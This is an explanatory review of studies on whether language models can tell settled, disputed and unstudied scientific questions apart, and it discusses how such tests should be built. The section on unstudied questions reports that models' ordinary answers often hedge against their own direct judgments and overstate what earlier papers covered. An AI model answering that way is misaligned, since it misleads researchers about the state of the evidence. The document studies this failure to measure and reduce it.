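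To call a question disputed, a model has to notice that findings conflict. *When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation* (Zeevi, Jensen and Strome, 2026) gave models sets of constraints that could not all be true and tested whether they chose the answer that satisfied the most. When the constraints were stated directly, GPT-5.6 Sol chose that answer 90% of the time and Claude Opus 5 chose it 96% of the time. When the same constraints appeared as reports from different laboratories, Claude Opus 5 often preferred the answer that fitted biological expectations, even though fewer reports supported it. GPT-5.6 Sol was less affected. A model's prior opinion can therefore influence how it reads the evidence, so asking models about the state of the evidence doesn't fully remove the effect of differences in their priors.

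### Recognising an unstudied question

*Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) tested whether models can tell that nobody has studied a question. The main set has 40 questions from papers newly accepted at a conference on language models. The papers appeared after the models' training, and Zyskind kept them out of the search results. Each model first answered an ordinary request to check whether anyone had studied the question. In a separate session, with the same search results, it had to answer yes or no.

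| Model | Judged the question unstudied | Said so plainly in its ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 8% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 38% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 100% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 78% | 48% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 92% | 35% |

Most of the other ordinary answers admitted that the question was open but said earlier papers had nearly answered it. The models often exaggerated what those papers covered. Of 43 such claims, 34 were wrong, and the models rejected 31 of the 34 when they checked the papers separately. On another set of questions, replacing the most closely related paper with a less relevant one reduced the share of hedged answers from 61% to 33%. When a paper had actually answered the question, models said so plainly 88% to 100% of the time.

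How a researcher asks the question can therefore determine what the models seem to agree on. When they had to answer yes or no, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 must both have judged at least 36 of the 40 questions unstudied. In their ordinary answers, both failed to say so plainly on at least 23 of the 40. Someone who coded only the ordinary answers would find the two models agreeing, wrongly, that much of this research had already been done.

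This gap may widen as models improve. Across 22 models given the same papers, the more capable ones judged the status more accurately, but their ordinary answers departed further from their judgments. Successive generations could therefore converge on the correct status when asked for it directly, while their ordinary answers became uniformly vague. Zyskind largely closed the gap by building each answer from the model's own yes-or-no judgment and its separate checks of the papers, which raised GPT-6 Astra's share of plain answers from 8% to 95%.

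Most of the questions concern machine learning, and AI models classified the answers. A hedged answer may also be less misleading than these figures suggest, because new research usually builds on related work. When Zyskind had other models read 240 of the answers and advise on the project, only one answer led them to advise dropping it.

### Unknown to the model or unknown to science

A model that answers "unknown" may be describing its own knowledge instead of the state of research. In *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) tested five open models on 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia, in Arabic and English. They asked every question eight times and counted a fact as unknown to a model if fewer than a quarter of the model's answers were right. Depending on the model and language, 67% to 93% of the facts were unknown to the model, although all of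 them were in an encyclopedia.

The models also mostly lacked the same facts. For each pair of models, the researchers divided the number of facts unknown to both by the number unknown to at least one. This ratio was 0.75 to 0.91 for models from different families, compared with 0.16 to 0.61 when calculated for known facts.

The title overstates the contrast, because large sets overlap more by chance. If two models each lacked a random 85% of the facts, the overlap would be 0.74 for unknown facts and 0.08 for known ones. The real overlap was 1.1 to 1.6 times the chance level for unknown facts and 5 to 12 times for known ones, so relative to chance, the models shared their knowledge even more than their ignorance. Still, five models could easily agree that they don't know a fact that anyone could look up.

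Models treated such gaps very differently on the claims that Ai and colleagues collected. Without web search, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered "uncertain" to 95% of the claims about atomic nuclei and 89% of those about planets, while Gemini 2.5 Flash did so for 7% and 3%. The specialists behind the databases consider all of these claims settled, so Claude's "uncertain" fairly described its own knowledge but would have been the wrong status label. Gemini almost always gave a verdict but was right on only 31% of the claims about nuclei and 46% of those about planets, partly because the researchers had removed claims that a model could answer correctly from memory.

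Searching the literature helps, but a poor search creates a different error. With five abstracts per claim, Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched the specialists on only 52% of 406 claims in molecular biology, partly because it treated a lack of support as a refutation. ProClaim, which runs on the same model but keeps searching and recording facts, reached 78% and 80% on the two databases.

It is therefore safer to ask a model separately whether it knows the answer and whether anyone has established it. The model should be able to search when it answers the second question.

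### Calling everything disputed

Models could agree on status simply by calling every question disputed. This would sound modest and would be right about many contested topics. A researcher can expose the habit by including settled questions, which work like anchor questions because their status is known. Suppose two models classify 50 settled and 50 disputed questions:

| Pair of models | Agreement | Correct on settled questions | Correct on disputed questions |
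|---|---|---|---|
| Both call everything disputed | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Both call everything settled | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Each is right 90% of the time, with independent errors | 82% | 90% | 90% |

The first pair would have looked perfect if the test had contained only the disputed questions. With both kinds of question, the first two pairs average 50% and the third averages 90%, even though the third has the lowest agreement. Kappa can't be calculated for the first two pairs because their chance agreement is 100%, which makes the formula divide by zero.

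The published tests often lack this balance. A model that called every question unstudied would score 100% on Zyskind's 40 conference questions, and one that never answered "uncertain" would lose no points on the ProClaim claims.

Each subject needs both settled and disputed questions. Otherwise, even in a test that mixes subjects, a model could score well by calling everything in nutrition disputed and everything in physics settled. Zyskind's second test included both studied and unstudied questions within subjects. The unstudied ones were made by taking questions that published papers had answered and changing one or more parts until searches found no answer. On these and questions about real and invented names, the six frontier models scored 89% to 99% when studied and unstudied questions counted equally, so they were clearly not giving every question the same label. But the test didn't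 include disputed questions, which are harder to recognise because a model has to compare findings instead of only looking for them.

### Who decides the status?

Another objection to status labels is that somebody has to decide which questions are disputed, and experts may disagree about that too. But researchers can check the published record even when they can't check the truth. For example, they can look up which missions searched for signs of life on Mars and what those missions reported, without knowing whether microbes lived there.

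Some labels for the state of the evidence are easier to verify than others. A single relevant study refutes "unstudied", although a search that finds nothing can't quite prove it. Specialists can count the studies on each side of a question and will mostly get the same totals. The label "leaning one way" is harder to verify because it often depends on judgments such as whether three small studies outweigh one large one.

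The published record can also mislead by omitting results. If researchers ran ten trials of a drug and journals published only the four that found a benefit, the question could look settled. Models that agreed that it was settled would describe the record accurately but be wrong about the evidence as a whole.

A fair test would give every model the same studies up to a fixed date, leave out any official rating, and have several specialists label the questions without seeing the models' answers. The researchers should also report how often the specialists agreed with one another. If two specialists gave the same label to only 70% of the questions, a model that agreed with one of them on 70% would match that specialist as often as the other specialist did.

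If successive generations of models matched the specialists' labels more often, on both settled and open questions, they would be converging on the state of the evidence, even if their credences about life on Mars stayed as far apart as before. If their credences converged but their labels and the weights they gave the evidence did not, the most likely reason would be that their starting points had become more similar.
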